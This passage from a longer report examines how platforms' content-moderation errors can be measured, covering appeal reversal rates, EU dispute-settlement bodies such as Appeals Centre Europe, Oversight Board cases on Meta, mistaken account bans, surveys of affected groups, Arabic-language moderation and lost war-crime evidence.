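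If *α* is the share of decisions that users appeal, *ρ* the reversal rate and *u* the error rate among decisions that nobody appealed, the overall error rate is

*e* = *αρ* + (1 − *α*)*u*

The platform knows *α* and *ρ*, but *u* has far more influence on the result:

| Error rate among the 9,700 unappealed removals | Total mistakes | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 0.9% |
| 5% | 575 | 5.8% |
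| 10% | 1,060 | 10.6% |
| 30% | 3,000 | 30% |

The error rate could be higher than 30 percent, and would reach 97.9 percent if every unappealed removal were wrong. People who know they broke a rule presumably appeal less often, which would keep *u* below 30 percent. But people who don't understand the notice or the appeal form also appeal less often, and the software may misjudge their posts more often than other people's. The calculation also assumes that the platform decided all 300 appeals correctly. If it wrongly rejected some, more than 90 of the appealed removals were mistakes.

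A platform can estimate *u* by having experts re-examine a random sample of unappealed decisions. If about one removal in ten was wrong, as Meta's own sampling suggested in late 2025, the platform in the example made about 1,000 mistakes, and appeals corrected 90 of them.

Comparing reversal rates across platforms or years is also misleading. Suppose the platform makes its appeal form harder to use, so that only people with the clearest cases persist. It now receives 150 appeals and grants 60. The reversal rate rises from 30 to 40 percent although the software hasn't changed, and 30 fewer people get their posts back.

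### The record of the dispute settlement bodies

*The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) reports that eleven certified bodies were hearing disputes by September 2026. They differ a great deal. The European Commission's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies under the Digital Services Act (DSA)* lists a Hungarian body that takes every type of dispute but works only in Hungarian, and a Maltese one, ADROIT, that covers subjects from online shopping to gambling. Ireland gained a second body in June 2026 (Coimisiún na Meán, *Second Out-of-Court Dispute Settlement Body in Ireland certified*, 2026).

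In the first half of 2025, out-of-court dispute settlement bodies in the EU reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of the cases they closed, according to the European Commission. Individual bodies now report much larger caseloads. *Article 21 of the DSA in Practice*, the first transparency report from the German body User Rights, analyses 8,749 proceedings from all 27 EU countries.

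Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, publishes the most detailed figures. The figures below come from its *Transparency Report* (2026), published in May, and from the report that followed in November, as described in its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) and EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026). The periods the two reports cover overlap by six months.

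| | April 2025 to March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes received | Over 24,000 | 43,000 |
| Eligible disputes | 12,400 | Over 19,600 |
| Decisions after seeing the content | 2,907 | Nearly 5,000 |
| Share of those against the platform | 59% | 74% |

Even at 43,000 disputes a year, there is only about one for every 1,900 internal appeals. Many disputes are ineligible because the user gives too little information or the complaint concerns something the centre doesn't cover, such as hacked accounts or copyright.

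Worse moderation is only one possible explanation for the rise from 59 to 74 percent. The centre began taking disputes about scams in December 2025, and Irish Legal News' *Appeals Centre Report shows social media platforms failing to remove fraud and* (2026) reports that it found a violation in 86 percent of over 1,000 cases where platforms had left up a suspected scam. Without about 1,000 such cases, the overall figure would still be around 71 percent, so scams explain only a small part of the rise. The rest could come from other changes in the mix of cases, stricter reviewers or poorer moderation.

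For the earlier period, the centre broke its results down by platform and type of decision, which the Commission did not do for internal appeals:

| Platform | Removals overturned | Decisions to leave content up overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 187 of 341 (55%) | 329 of 599 (55%) |
| Instagram | 78 of 167 (47%) | 547 of 770 (71%) |
| TikTok | 41 of 83 (49%) | 353 of 564 (63%) |
| YouTube | No figure | 121 of 227 (53%) |

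The results for each rule may be more useful to a platform. Under the rules on restricted goods and services, the centre overturned 65 of 100 removals but none of the 19 decisions to leave content up. For hate speech, it overturned 45 percent of removals and 70 percent of decisions to leave posts up. These cases aren't representative, but they suggest which rules a platform might check for over-removal and which for missed violations.

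### Cases decided by default

If a platform doesn't send the disputed content within 30 days, Appeals Centre Europe may make a default decision, in which the user wins without anyone judging the case. If the post is still online, reviewers may use the link instead. In the year to March 2026, 7,378 of the 10,285 decisions (72 percent) were defaults.

Users' success rate is much higher when it includes default decisions, which they win because the platform did not respond. Users won 88 percent of all decisions but only 59 percent of those in which someone reviewed the content. Appeals Centre Europe's first *Transparency Report* (2025) covered about 1,500 decisions. According to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act*, the centre overturned the platform's decision in over three-quarters of these, including cases where the platform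 had not responded.

Disputes about suspended accounts were the least likely to be reviewed, although people who have lost an account have the strongest claim to a hearing. Suspensions made up 44 percent of eligible disputes. By the end of March 2026 the centre had received more than 5,000 of these disputes and had reviewed the content in fewer than 150. It overturned the suspension in about 35 percent of the cases it reviewed.

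Platforms give various reasons for not sending material. Some tell the centre that they can't find the post, and some argue that suspensions for repeated violations fall outside Article 21, which the centre disputes. The request itself may be part of the problem, because the centre asks for the last post that led to the suspension. Most of these users had supposedly broken rules about accounts, and a breach such as using a false identity may not involve any particular post.

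YouTube also objected on privacy grounds. According to *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* (2025), it said that the centre lacked the safeguards needed to share users' data. The two later signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube sent its first posts, but if privacy was the main obstacle, the agreement has done little to remove it. Appeals Centre Europe reported in November that it had asked Google, YouTube's owner, for more than 850 pieces of content between October 2025 and September 2026. It received only two of those it needed from Google because they were no longer public.

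### Whether platforms comply

A user who wins after a full review may still get nothing, because the ruling doesn't bind the platform. Platforms don't consistently tell the centre whether they have carried out its decisions, so nobody can calculate a compliance rate.

The Appeals Centre Europe report from May describes some successes. Meta restored a Czech photographer's artistic nude, with access limited to adults, about three months after the photographer filed the dispute. TikTok carried out a ruling in favour of a Romanian user whose account it had suspended for hate speech. But TikTok left up a video in which an AI-generated voice made a newsreader appear to report false news about the war in Ukraine, even after the centre found that it broke TikTok's rules.

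The largest group of cases with any information on compliance came from three organisations that monitor hate speech, which brought over 1,000 disputes about posts that platforms had left up. The centre reviewed the content and ruled against the platforms in 68 percent, or roughly 700 cases. It knew of only "a handful" in which a platform had acted on the decision. In the others, the platforms had rejected the decision or not replied.

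A platform may have a good reason for not following a ruling. The centre judges whether a decision followed the platform's own rules, and the platform may sincerely believe it understands those rules better. But if it ignores a ruling without explanation, the user cannot tell whether it disagreed with the ruling or neglected it.

A delayed decision helps the user less, even when the platform complies with it. The centre took an average of 65 days to decide a case in the year to March 2026, and has since cut that by about two weeks.

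### Who appeals

The three organisations submitted about half of the disputes that the centre reviewed that year over content that platforms had left up. The centre ruled for Slovakia's digiQ in 84 percent of its cases, for Poland's "Never Again" Association in 64 percent and for the Belgium-based Media Diversity Institute Global in 67 percent. Trained staff who know a platform's rules will pick stronger cases than most users would, so a high success rate may be due to case selection as much as to poor moderation.

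Such groups also change which errors come to light. Douek noted that people appealed to the Oversight Board mostly over their own removed posts. At Appeals Centre Europe, 39 percent of eligible disputes sought the removal of content, while 16 percent sought to restore the user's own content. Organisations can therefore offset the tendency of appeals to expose mainly wrongful removals, at least in the subjects and languages they monitor.

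The same selection affects comparisons between countries. Belgium, Lithuania, Cyprus, Malta and Slovakia had the highest numbers of eligible disputes per person. Two of those countries are home to campaigning organisations that file disputes in bulk, so the ranking may reflect where these organisations work rather than where platforms make the most mistakes.

Many people never learn that they can take a dispute to an outside body. In 2025 Appeals Centre Europe complained that platforms were keeping dispute bodies "Europe's best-kept secret". That July, a network of these bodies asked TikTok to tell its users about them more clearly and accessibly. TikTok said it expected to make changes by the end of the year, but it didn't answer a follow-up letter in December.

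Language is a further obstacle. The centre reviews posts in most languages spoken in the EU, but users must complete its form in Dutch, English, French, German, Italian, Polish or Spanish. A Slovak campaign group can manage that more easily than a Slovak pensioner can.

Researchers can avoid some of this selection by choosing the posts themselves and following each one from the start. HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse, tested five large platforms this way for *Rights without reach* (2025). It reported 301 posts that it considered criminal, made 134 internal complaints and brought 50 cases before four dispute bodies. Because it knew how many posts it started with, it could count failures at each stage, which a dispute body can't do. The posts still don't represent everything users report, and few users would pursue a complaint through three stages.

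### Fees and quality

Sullivan and colleagues argue that the way the bodies are paid rewards volume over quality. All eleven are free for users, and the platform pays whether it wins or loses. The three writers are connected to one side of the dispute, since they write from their experience with the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, which runs a working group of platforms on the subject.

In 2018 and 2019, Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec ran a laboratory experiment in which participants played a game that imitated content moderation. In some versions, users could appeal the platform's decisions to an outside body. This option made the platform's decisions more accurate. But the outside body's ruling was binding, and users had to pay a significant fee to complain. The platform refunded the fee and paid the outside body only if the user won.

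These payments gave both sides a reason to be careful, since users with weak cases risked losing their money and platforms could avoid the cost by deciding correctly. The Commission's first draft of the DSA in 2020 used this model. The final law made rulings non-binding and user fees optional and nominal. Competition then eliminated the fees, because users can choose a body that charges nothing. Appeals Centre Europe announced a 5-euro fee but never charged it, and the Italian body dropped its 10-euro fee. Hungary's regulator abolished a fee of about 10 euros in March 2026, saying it was a barrier to access.

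The critics' point about the platform's incentives is strong. If a platform pays the same amount whether its decision was right or wrong, accuracy saves it money only by reducing the number of disputes. If it ignores a request for the disputed content, it risks only a non-binding ruling against it.

Bringing back the user's fee is harder to justify while rulings are non-binding. Suppose getting a post back is worth *V* euros to a user, the fee is *F*, the platform carries out a share *c* of the rulings it loses, and the user gets the fee back after winning. Complaining is worthwhile only if the user's chance of winning, *p*, satisfies

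*p* > *F* / (*F* + *cV*)

If the fee is 10 euros and the post is worth 10 euros to the user, an appeal is worth filing only when the chance of winning is above 50 percent, assuming platforms always comply. If they comply one time in five, the chance must be above 83 percent. A fee that discouraged only weak complaints in the laboratory could therefore discourage many good ones in practice.

The caseloads don't show whether making complaints free has lowered their quality. Almost half of the disputes that Appeals Centre Europe received in the year to March 2026 were ineligible, as critics would expect. But users won most of the cases that reviewers examined, so most complaints don't seem to be hopeless. Critics could answer that the body decides who wins. Since users choose where to take a dispute, a body with a reputation for siding with them may get more cases and fees.

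The bodies put most of the blame on platforms. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues at User Rights and the company Tremau, argues that the system already delivers value but that platforms' limited participation and poor information-sharing hold it back. It discusses stronger incentives, better technical infrastructure and ways to feed results back to platforms. In November, Appeals Centre Europe likewise called on platforms to send the content for every eligible dispute, and said it had more than doubled its review team to handle the growth. These arguments explain the default decisions well, but they don't address the concern that a body paid per case benefits from more cases.

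People have also questioned the independence of Appeals Centre Europe because it started with a one-time grant from the trust that funds the Oversight Board, which Meta funded. Euronews (2024) reported that the Commission, when asked about this, pointed to the conditions every certified body must meet, including impartiality. The centre's published results don't suggest any obvious leniency towards Meta. It overturned decisions to leave posts up more often for Instagram than for TikTok, though the cases differed.

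A fair test of quality would be to give the same 200 disputes to several dispute settlement bodies and to outside experts, without showing any of them the others' rulings. If one body ruled for users far more often than the experts did, its fees would be worth examining. The European Commission has commissioned a study of the bodies, including their cost structures and platforms' data-sharing, according to Tar (2026), in *EU DSA dispute settlement study includes focus on platform data and enforcement*.

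### Whether reversals change the system

Platforms could learn a great deal about their software from fifty million reversals, but it is mostly unknown whether they do. A platform can restore a post without changing anything else, as Meta did when it left the Colombian cartoon in its image bank.

The dispute bodies have limited means of making platforms correct the systems and instructions behind wrong decisions. Appeals Centre Europe rules on individual disputes and doesn't include general observations about policy in its decisions. Its May report describes posts and accounts that platforms restored, but no case in which a platform corrected a classifier, a threshold or its instructions to reviewers after losing a dispute.

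The centre passes patterns in its cases on to regulators. In March 2026 the Commission and the board of national regulators invited it to contribute to a report on the risks that large platforms create. It submitted cases from the three organisations, including hate speech in Slovak that the platforms' automated filters had missed or that had never been assessed. Regulators can then ask a platform why its software performs badly in Slovak, which a ruling on a single post would not require it to explain. The centre hopes its decisions on scams will help regulators in the same way.

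Platforms could show that they learn from appeals without revealing how their software works. They could set aside posts they had wrongly removed and later restored, keep them out of the training data, and run each new version of the software on them. If the software removed 1,000 harmless posts in January and the June version would still remove 900 of them, the appeals have changed little. If it would remove only 200, the platform would also have to test it on posts that did break the rules, because software that had merely become more lenient would also remove fewer harmless posts.

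## Surveys and investigations of wrongful moderation

Reversals on appeal show that platforms often change their decisions, but not why their software went wrong. To find the cause, someone has to trace a single mistake back through the system, as the Oversight Board does, or gather accounts from the people affected, as researchers and journalists do. This work can show how errors arise and how they harm people, but not how common they are, because investigators pick cases that look wrong or important, and people who have lost something are the most likely to come forward.

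### How the Oversight Board works

Users who have exhausted Meta's appeals over a post can take the dispute to the Oversight Board, and Meta can refer cases itself. A panel of five members prepares each decision, and a majority of the whole Board must approve it. According to the Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, all its case decisions bind Meta, including short "summary" decisions on posts where Meta reversed its decision after the Board selected the case. The Board's recommendations about rules and software aren't binding, but Meta responds to each one publicly. Meta had responded to 326 by the end of 2025, and it committed to implement 80 percent of them or explore whether it could. The 80 percent may include recommendations that Meta explored and then refused.

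Meta funds the Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take back money it has already put in. *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding* (Carozza) reports that the funding now runs through 2028. Meta didn't disclose the new amount, but in 2024 it promised at least $30 million a year for three years, according to *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running* (Tolomia, 2026). If the Board makes a ruling Meta dislikes this year, the trust protects its existing funding, but Meta still decides whether to fund it after 2028.

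The Board hears very few cases. It numbers each post separately, and a decision about slurs in positive contexts took numbers 36 to 40 in the 2026 series, which suggests that the Board rules on dozens of posts a year. Meta can receive millions of appeals in a month. At 100 posts a year, $30 million would come to $300,000 a post, which is worthwhile only if each case changes how Meta treats many others. The Board therefore favours cases that could affect many users, are critical to public debate or raise important questions about Meta's policies (Oversight Board, *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case*, 2026), so the share of decisions it overturns cannot be used to estimate Meta's error rate.

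### The breast cancer image

The user posted the breast cancer image in October 2020 as part of an awareness campaign, but it was offline during the campaign. Facebook (now Meta) restored it only in early December, after the Oversight Board had chosen the case. The user had first appealed to the company, but the Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* leaves open whether any person looked at that appeal. Facebook argued that the Board should drop the case because the post was back, and that it didn't matter whether software or a person had made the decision. If the Board had agreed, the company could have ended any inquiry into its software by restoring the post.

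The removal notice cited Instagram's Community Guidelines, which allowed pictures of breastfeeding and mastectomy scars but didn't mention breast cancer awareness. Facebook's Community Standards did, and they also applied on Instagram, but nobody had told Instagram users that the Standards took precedence. A user who looked up the rule in the notice would have concluded that the removal was correct.

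Meta and the Board disagree about the cause. The Board found that the software had failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer" in Portuguese. Meta's *Case on breast cancer symptoms and nudity* denies this. It says that the company's model does take text into account, but that the words "breast cancer" can't guarantee an exemption because people who post forbidden nudity also use them to get past the software. Meta attributes the error to a shortage of training examples, since posts about breast cancer are very rare compared with posts that break the nudity rule. Outsiders can't tell who is right. Meta promised better text recognition, which would help if the Board is right, as well as more training examples and more human review, which would help if Meta is right.

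The improved software went live in July 2021. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* reports that the software sent 2,500 extra posts to reviewers in 30 days of 2023. At that rate, it would send about 30,000 a year, a large effect for a case about one picture. The number of those posts that reviewers left up would be a better measure of the benefit, because some presumably did break the rule.

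Meta was more resistant to the Board's more general recommendations, which were to tell users when software had made a decision, let them appeal to a person, and publish how often human review reversed automated removals. In February 2021 it agreed only to assess whether these were feasible. It worried that mentioning automation might confuse people who already had opinions about machines, and said it typically launched automated removal only where the software was at least as accurate as reviewers. EU law has since required platforms to disclose their use of automation.

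### The Colombian police cartoon

In the Colombian case, the software only had to recognise a picture that people had already judged. A user posted the cartoon as a comment in September 2020. Meta's software removed it 16 months later, after matching it with a picture in an image bank for criminal organisations. The comment had only three recorded views and nobody had reported it, according to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022).

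Meta told the Board that two reviewers had to agree before an image could enter this kind of bank. The cartoon was added anyway, so requiring a second approval, an obvious remedy, isn't enough by itself. The Board's decision doesn't explain how the mistake happened.

Of the 215 users who appealed to Meta, 210 won. The user who went to the Board had lost their appeal. Meta upheld that removal under its rule on violence and incitement instead of its original reason, the rule on dangerous organisations, but neither rule justified it. The users who won had nothing left to appeal, so if Meta had decided every appeal correctly, no user could have brought the cartoon to the Board, and the image might have stayed in the bank for longer.

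The successful appeals led Meta's system to alert an engineering team around the time of the removal, but nobody had reviewed the bank entry by the time the Board raised the case a month later. The Board couldn't establish whether the engineers had told the people responsible for deciding whether the cartoon broke a rule. So Meta had the information it needed but no deadline for acting on it.

Meta told the Board how many people had their posts of the cartoon removed but barred it from publishing the number, saying it wouldn't accurately reflect the quality of the system. The 215 appeals would imply about 7,200 removals if 3 percent of affected users appealed, or about 720 if 30 percent did.

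Once the Board had taken the case, Meta restored the remaining copies and cancelled the penalties on the accounts. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, also describes changes to the banks. The most relevant is an "appeals circuit breaker", which suspends an entry after a small number of successful appeals until someone has reviewed it again. A limit of ten, for example, would have protected most of the people who appealed and everyone who didn't. Meta said some teams already used such tools and it expected more to adopt them, but it set no single standard for all banks. It refused to publish how often people put harmless content in the banks, arguing that the figures would be misleading because a later step may correct an earlier error, although in this case a later step corrected 210 removals without fixing their cause.

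### The disabled Instagram account

Until 2026, Meta's Oversight Board couldn't help people who had lost an account because it took appeals only about specific posts, as Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board wants to expand its powers in 2026* explains. Meta chose the Board's first account case, which was a pilot. Meta's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026) describes the case, which involved a widely followed Instagram account that had repeatedly broken the rules, and five of its posts from December 2024 to July 2025.

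Two posts from one account showed a bullseye over a journalist's face. According to the Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), Meta didn't review either threat promptly, and the journalist got a response only because she knew people who worked there. After her contacts' first complaint, Meta removed a different post that insulted her. It found the threats and permanently disabled the account only after a second complaint. Someone without such contacts would have had no effective way to get help.

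The Board upheld the ban. The threats were credible, and the account holder had ignored many earlier warnings. But it found several faults in how Meta penalises accounts:

- Meta had restricted the account ten times, and each time only stopped it from broadcasting live. Instagram has no temporary suspensions, so there was nothing between this mild penalty and a permanent ban.
- One of Meta's pages said users might lose the ability to post for 30 days after five strikes, and another said ten.
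- For a violation serious enough to justify an immediate ban, reviewers weigh factors such as "user behavior and recent activity". These are so broad that two reviewers could easily reach opposite decisions about the same account.

More than 750 people and groups sent comments that met the Board's terms, compared with 24 for the breast cancer case and four for the cartoon case. Most comments came from users who didn't understand why Meta had disabled their accounts or thought the decision was wrong. Some reported that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board replied that an appeal is pointless if it runs the same decision through the same automated process. It asked for written appeals, human review of borderline cases, and figures on how many accounts platforms disable under each rule.

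These were principles for the whole industry, because the Board made no formal recommendations in the pilot. Meta welcomed the decision and pointed out that the Board had upheld the ban, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*. In December 2026 the Oversight Board announced a second account case, about a profile with a picture of Romanian fascist leaders and a racial slur in its name. Meta referred this case too, and the account holder hadn't appealed. The Board has therefore not yet examined a ban that the user calls a mistake, which is the kind most commenters complained about.

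### Mistaken account bans

In 2025 thousands of people said that Meta had banned them after wrongly accusing them of sharing child sexual abuse material. The Annapurna Express' *Meta faces backlash over erroneous Instagram and Facebook bans*, which summarises BBC reporting, describes lost photographs, disrupted businesses and a petition with over 36,000 signatures. Meta acknowledged a problem with Facebook Groups but denied a wider one. In ABC7 News' *7 On Your Side helps restore Facebook, Instagram accounts*, a user named Urbina recalls that Meta rejected an appeal in less than a minute. Meta restored the accounts after a reporter asked about them.

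*Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises similar cases found by a *New York Times* investigation in July 2026. Camille Hanson and her husband, who taught English to nearly a million followers, lost their accounts over alleged fraud. Meta rejected her appeal a week later and told her she couldn't ask for another review. It never told her which post had broken the rules, according to Notebookcheck. The Hansons run their business from Portugal, where EU law entitles users to the facts behind a decision and to an independent review. But platforms rarely supply the content that Appeals Centre Europe needs to review a suspension.

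Meta deleted the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth organisation in New York, over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken the accounts over. If the hackers posted such material, the software may have classified it correctly even though Meta punished the wrong person. Checking the posts again would not reveal this mistake, so a reviewer would have to look at who had logged in and when, or read Rodney's explanation.

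Meta's spokesman repeated the company's claim that its new AI tools make fewer mistakes than people, and said that its older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. If that is true, these cases provide little evidence about how well language models moderate. They still show that Meta's appeals process failed to correct the mistakes before reporters got involved.

Such stories are compatible with almost any error rate. The Independent's *Facebook deletes millions of accounts in ‘heartbreaking’ purge* reported that Facebook deleted more than 10 million accounts in the first half of 2025 in a campaign against spam. If one deletion in 1,000 had been wrong, 10,000 people would have been affected, enough to account for every news report and many forums full of complaints. If one in ten had been wrong, a million would have been affected. By July 2026 more than 60,000 people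 had signed a petition for explanations and human appeals, but this doesn't establish the error rate either, because some of them may never have lost an account and many people who did lose one won't have signed.

In October 2026 Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest movement against President Trump, during a day of nationwide demonstrations. *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest* (Legum, 2026) reports that the account was offline for about 90 minutes and couldn't post for roughly another two hours. Meta apologised and said that posting, sharing or commenting very often had triggered an automated system. No Kings answered that it had posted only a handful of times in the previous day. Meta then said that security software had detected an AI tool reading profiles, posts and hashtags at about four times the earlier volume. The two explanations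 don't match, because the second is about reading content rather than posting it, and only Meta has the records that would show which is right.

Legum lists the suspension among several errors affecting Trump's critics, including restrictions on the accounts of Brazil's President Lula and the suspension of Albanian protest groups. Meta didn't answer when he asked whether the administration had contacted it about No Kings. The list is a good reason to investigate, but it can't establish political bias because it includes no count of comparable mistakes affecting Trump's supporters.

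The Oversight Board (2026) focused on the safeguards, asking why Meta hadn't put No Kings in its cross-check programme, under which a person reviews decisions about certain important accounts before they take effect. Cross-check could well have prevented this suspension, but it doesn't protect someone like Hanson unless Meta considers her account important enough to include.

### Surveys of affected groups

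Surveys can count mistakes across groups, at least as users remember them. In 2021 Oliver Haimson and colleagues published two surveys in which three groups reported losing posts and accounts more often than other users. The groups described very different removals:

| Group | Content they often reported losing | Relation to the platform's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Political conservatives | Offensive posts, misinformation, posts about Covid-19, hate speech | Often broke them |
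| Transgender people | Posts classed as adult, criticism of dominant groups, posts on transgender or queer subjects | Often within them or in a grey area |
| Black people | Posts about racism and racial justice | Often within them or in a grey area |

A platform that compared only the number of removals would treat these as the same problem. If the descriptions are accurate, many removals of conservatives' posts were correct, while many removals of transgender and Black users' posts were wrongful or at least debatable. But the researchers had to rely on participants' own accounts of their posts. People may leave out the part that broke a rule, and they can't report a demotion they never noticed.

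In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Mohsen Mosleh and colleagues followed 9,000 politically active Twitter users from the 2020 US election. Users who had shared pro-Trump hashtags were later suspended 4.4 times as often as those who had shared pro-Biden hashtags. The pro-Trump users had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, even when politically balanced groups of ordinary people judged the quality. A neutral rule against misinformation could therefore have produced a large gap in suspensions. The study doesn't prove that it did, since Twitter didn't disclose why it had suspended each account.

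### Arabic and Palestinian content

EFF, citing a leaked figure, wrote that Meta's software for detecting terrorist content "incorrectly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language content 77 percent of the time". This probably means that 77 percent of the Arabic posts it deleted were nonviolent, which would make its precision 23 percent. Read literally, the wording means that the software deleted 77 percent of all nonviolent Arabic posts, which is far less plausible because Facebook would have lost most of its Arabic content.

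That precision is very poor for software that deletes posts automatically, but precision alone doesn't measure how likely an Arabic speaker was to lose a harmless post. The figure also covers only Arabic, so it cannot be used to show unequal treatment.

Meta commissioned the consultancy BSR to review its moderation of Arabic and Hebrew content during the fighting in Israel and Gaza in May 2021. BSR's review, published in September 2022, found that, relative to the number of users, Meta had wrongly removed more content in Arabic than in Hebrew and had left up more violations in Hebrew. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. Arabic posts may also have gone to reviewers who didn't know the Palestinian dialect.

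BSR also explained why Meta had blocked the hashtag #AlAqsa, which refers to the mosque in Jerusalem. A contractor's employee had copied terms from a US government list that included the Al-Aqsa Brigades, an armed group. As with the Colombian cartoon, one person's mistaken entry in a list affected many users. BSR found unintentional bias against Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users, but no intentional bias at Meta. BSR had access to internal data, so its comparison is stronger than any outsider's, but Meta paid for the work and readers can't repeat the analysis.

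The next war in Gaza brought new complaints, some about the lower thresholds that Meta introduced in October 2023. Human Rights Watch collected 1,050 cases from that October and November, and all but one concerned peaceful support for Palestinians. It had publicly asked people to send examples, so the imbalance reflects who responded more than it reflects Meta's error rates. The case details are more useful. In over 300 cases, users couldn't appeal because the appeal function didn't work, a failure that wouldn't appear in any reversal rate.

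Some posts are wrongly removed because the rule itself is flawed. In 2024 the Oversight Board examined Meta's treatment of the Arabic word "shaheed", which is often translated as "martyr" but has several meanings. Meta had been removing posts that used the word for anyone on its list of dangerous individuals, even in news reports, and it probably accounted for more removals than any other word. A perfectly accurate classifier would have removed even more of these posts. The Board recommended ending the blanket ban, and Meta largely agreed. According to EFF, researchers in the region still report excessive removals and say there is now almost no way to get a remedy.

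### Lost evidence of war crimes

Some removals harm people who never had an account. Videos posted online can help to prosecute war crimes. In 2017, for example, the International Criminal Court issued an arrest warrant for the Libyan commander Mahmoud al-Werfalli that relied partly on videos of killings posted on social media. Software may delete such a video within seconds, before any investigator has seen it. EFF studied this problem in 2019 with the human rights groups Witness and Syrian Archive.

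Human Rights Watch warned in 2020 that nobody can know how much potential evidence is disappearing, as EFF recounts. The organisation had checked the links in its own reports and found that about 11 percent of the social media posts cited since 2007 were gone. This is better evidence than a collection of complaints because it starts from a list of posts that existed. But users had probably deleted some of the missing posts, and the list excluded posts that vanished before a researcher could cite them.

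Appeals can do little about this loss. The person who uploaded the video may be dead, in hiding or the perpetrator. A video that celebrates a killing also breaks most platforms' rules, so removing it may be correct. Human Rights Watch proposed that platforms take such material out of public view but preserve it in an archive for investigators. The archive would need strict access rules, because it would also hold images of victims and posts by people the software had wrongly classified as terrorists.
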